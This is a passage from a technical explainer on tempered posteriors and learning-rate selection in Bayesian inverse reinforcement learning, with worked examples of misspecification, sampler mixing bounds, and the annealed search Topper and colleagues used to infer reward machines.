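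In a simulation where part of the model was wrong, both versions predicted new data better than either ordinary Bayesian inference or ignoring the suspect data. Ordinary Bayesian inference did better when the model was correct. Lee and colleagues also sorted uses of words by meaning and measured the squared error of each result against human labels. For "mouse", the error fell from 0.047 at η = 1 to 0.034 at η = 0.3. For "bug", their method also selected about 0.3, where the error was 0.330, higher than the 0.300 at η = 1 and the 0.265 at η = 0.4.

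Prediction and inference can require very different values of the exponent η. In one of Thomas and Corander's examples, the model assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 for data whose real standard deviation is 3.01. With 1,000 observations, the best η for prediction is about one millionth. This gives the posterior for the mean a standard deviation of about 3, which makes up for the noise missing from the model but greatly overstates the uncertainty about the mean, since the data determine it to within about 0.1. Wu and Martin's formula for correct intervals gives an η of about 0.0011, more than a thousand times larger. An η tuned only to predict the walker's next choice may therefore be unsuitable for inferring the walker's rewards.

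It may not even be possible to tell from the predictions which η was used. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that, as the record grows, predictions at any fixed η approach those of the single best-fitting parameter. If 80% of the evenings in a long record were spent at the park, the predicted probability of a park evening will be close to 80% at every fixed η.

Zafar and Nicholls proposed a rule that needs less computation: simulate data from the fitted model and pick the smallest η at which the real data do not look unusual. The rule improved predictions in their word-sense problem, but they did not claim that it works in general. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that the rule fails in a standard linear regression with a flat prior. The check gives the same result at every η if the noise variance is known, and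 its result does not depend on the data if the variance is unknown. In Le's simulations, the rule chose the smallest η available, and its 90% prediction intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out data.

Researchers are still proposing new rules for choosing the learning rate, as in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) and *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026).

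### What tempering cannot repair

Tempering slows the posterior's approach to the best-fitting reward function but does not change which one fits best. In the earlier example, the walker's true β was 0.5 and the observer's only wrong candidate put the road 0.1 ahead. At an assumed β of 10, the odds in favour of that candidate reached about two trillion to one after ten evenings. Tempering with η = 0.1 reduces the typical odds after ten evenings to 17 to 1, still in favour of the wrong candidate, and they reach two trillion to one after a hundred evenings.

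Lowering β from 10 to 1 reduces the exponent by the same factor and reverses the result. The true reward function then predicts the walker's behaviour better than the rival does, and the odds in its favour typically reach 20 to 1 after about 190 evenings. Tempering would have kept this observer from acting too soon on a short record, but reaching the right answer requires a better β.

If the prior is informative, tempering moves the estimate toward the prior. With a Gaussian prior of width 1 and β = 1, the most probable gap after 16 park evenings out of 20 is 1.08. Setting η to 1/4 lowers the gap to 0.68 and the predicted share of park evenings from 75% to 66%. This helps only if the prior is closer to the truth than the fitted model is.

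No published experiment appears to test whether tempered or untempered posteriors recover rewards better in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The field's theory of misspecification does not answer this question either. Skalse and Abate analyse what an observer would infer from a fully known policy. With unlimited data, every fixed positive η leads to the same best-fitting reward functions, so any benefit from tempering would have to appear in short or repetitive records.

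### Why a sharp likelihood is hard to sample

Researchers also flatten likelihoods purely to help samplers move between reward functions. Many Bayesian methods explore reward functions by small random steps, accepting a worse candidate with probability equal to its posterior divided by the current one's. With seven park evenings out of ten and β = 5, a sampler would accept a step from R_park to R_road about once in 485 million attempts. If the posterior has several separate peaks, the sampler can stay near one and never reach the others.

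The rationality coefficient has the same effect in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 bound on sampling time. The number of steps their sampler needs to get within an error ε of the posterior is at most proportional to

N² × R_max² × L² × exp(2c) × log(1/ε)

Here N is the number of states, L limits how steeply the log posterior changes with the rewards, and c limits how far it departs from a concave shape, which would have no separate peaks. Their proof gives

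c = 2αN R_max / (1 − γ)

The requirement that R_max shrink in proportion to 1/N makes c a constant, but exp(2c) can still be enormous. If R_max is 1/N and γ = 0.9, exp(2c) is about 2 × 10^17 at α = 1 and 7 × 10^86 at α = 5. The proof also sums only N action values, one per state. In a longer record, the number of choices replaces N, so c grows with the record even if the rewards shrink as required.

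This is an upper bound, and a real sampler may need far fewer steps. The formula omits the normalising sum, so raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 has the same effect on the bound as dividing α by ten. At α = 1, either change reduces the factor from 2 × 10^17 to 55.

Flattening the likelihood does not have to change the answer. *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) runs several copies of a sampler at different temperatures and lets them swap positions. The copies with flatter distributions move easily between peaks, and the swaps pass their positions to the copy that samples the real posterior. The observer uses only the samples from that copy.

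Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature and cools gradually. *Conditional Matrix Flows for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2023), which infers networks of related variables, divides the log posterior by a falling temperature T. It takes the result at T = 1 as the Bayesian posterior and the result at the end of cooling as the single best estimate. Dividing the whole log posterior by T changes the heights of the peaks but not their positions.

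### When the search temperature changes the answer

Topper and colleagues introduced a temperature to help with search, but it became part of their statistical model. Their 2024 method infers reward machines, which are reward functions with a small number of memory states. Because it is unclear what an average of several such machines would mean, they used simulated annealing to look for the most probable one.

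Ordinary annealing would flatten the prior along with the likelihood. Topper and colleagues flattened only the likelihood, so that the prior would keep some influence at their rationality coefficient of 50. Their search moves from R₁ to R₂ with probability

min( 1, [ P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁) ]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁) )

At the end, they return the candidate with the highest score at the lowest temperature in the schedule. The score is the likelihood raised to the power 1/T, multiplied by the prior, which is a tempered posterior with η = 1/T. The printed formula for the score uses the posterior where the acceptance rule uses the likelihood. Taken literally, the formula would raise the prior to a power of at most 1.02 in these experiments, which makes almost no difference.

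They tested the method on three gridworlds, where the demonstrator had to reach a recharging station while staying dry, bring coffee to an office, or choose between weak and strong coffee. If every episode ran to its full length, the final temperatures imply:

| Task | Recorded choices | Final T | η | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 25,000 | 200 | 0.005 | 125 |
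| Coffee | 10,000 | 300 | 0.0033 | 33 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 30,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 600 |

The method still models the demonstrator with a coefficient of 50, even though dividing 50 by 200 gives 0.25. With two actions and a value gap of 0.1, it assigns the better action a probability of 99.3%. A coefficient of 0.25 would lower that probability to 50.6%.

The final temperature affects the answer only through the prior, so with a uniform prior the same candidate would score highest at every T. Topper and colleagues used a prior that favours simple machines. In the recharging task, which uses a three-state machine, a transition that stays in the same state is three times as probable as one that moves to a particular other state. To score higher, a machine with one extra move therefore has to improve the log-likelihood by more than about 1.1 at T = 1 and about 220 at T = 200. With a coefficient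 of 50, each choice worth 1 less than the best one lowers the log-likelihood by at least 50, so five such choices under the simpler machine could be enough to outweigh the prior's penalty on the extra move.

The coefficient of 50, the prior and the final temperature thus help define which reward machine is best. The starting temperature, the rate of cooling and the size of the random changes only affect whether the search finds it. They can still matter in practice, because each run considered 1,000 to 10,000 candidates out of millions. Topper and colleagues ran the search three times for each task and kept the candidate with the highest score.

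Policies trained on the inferred rewards did as well as the noisy demonstrator in the recharging task. They did better in the other two tasks, with average rewards of 0.68 against the demonstrator's 0.55 and 2.0 against its 1.37. These results show that the whole procedure can work on small problems, but not whether tempering helped, because Topper and colleagues did not report which candidates would have won at T = 1.
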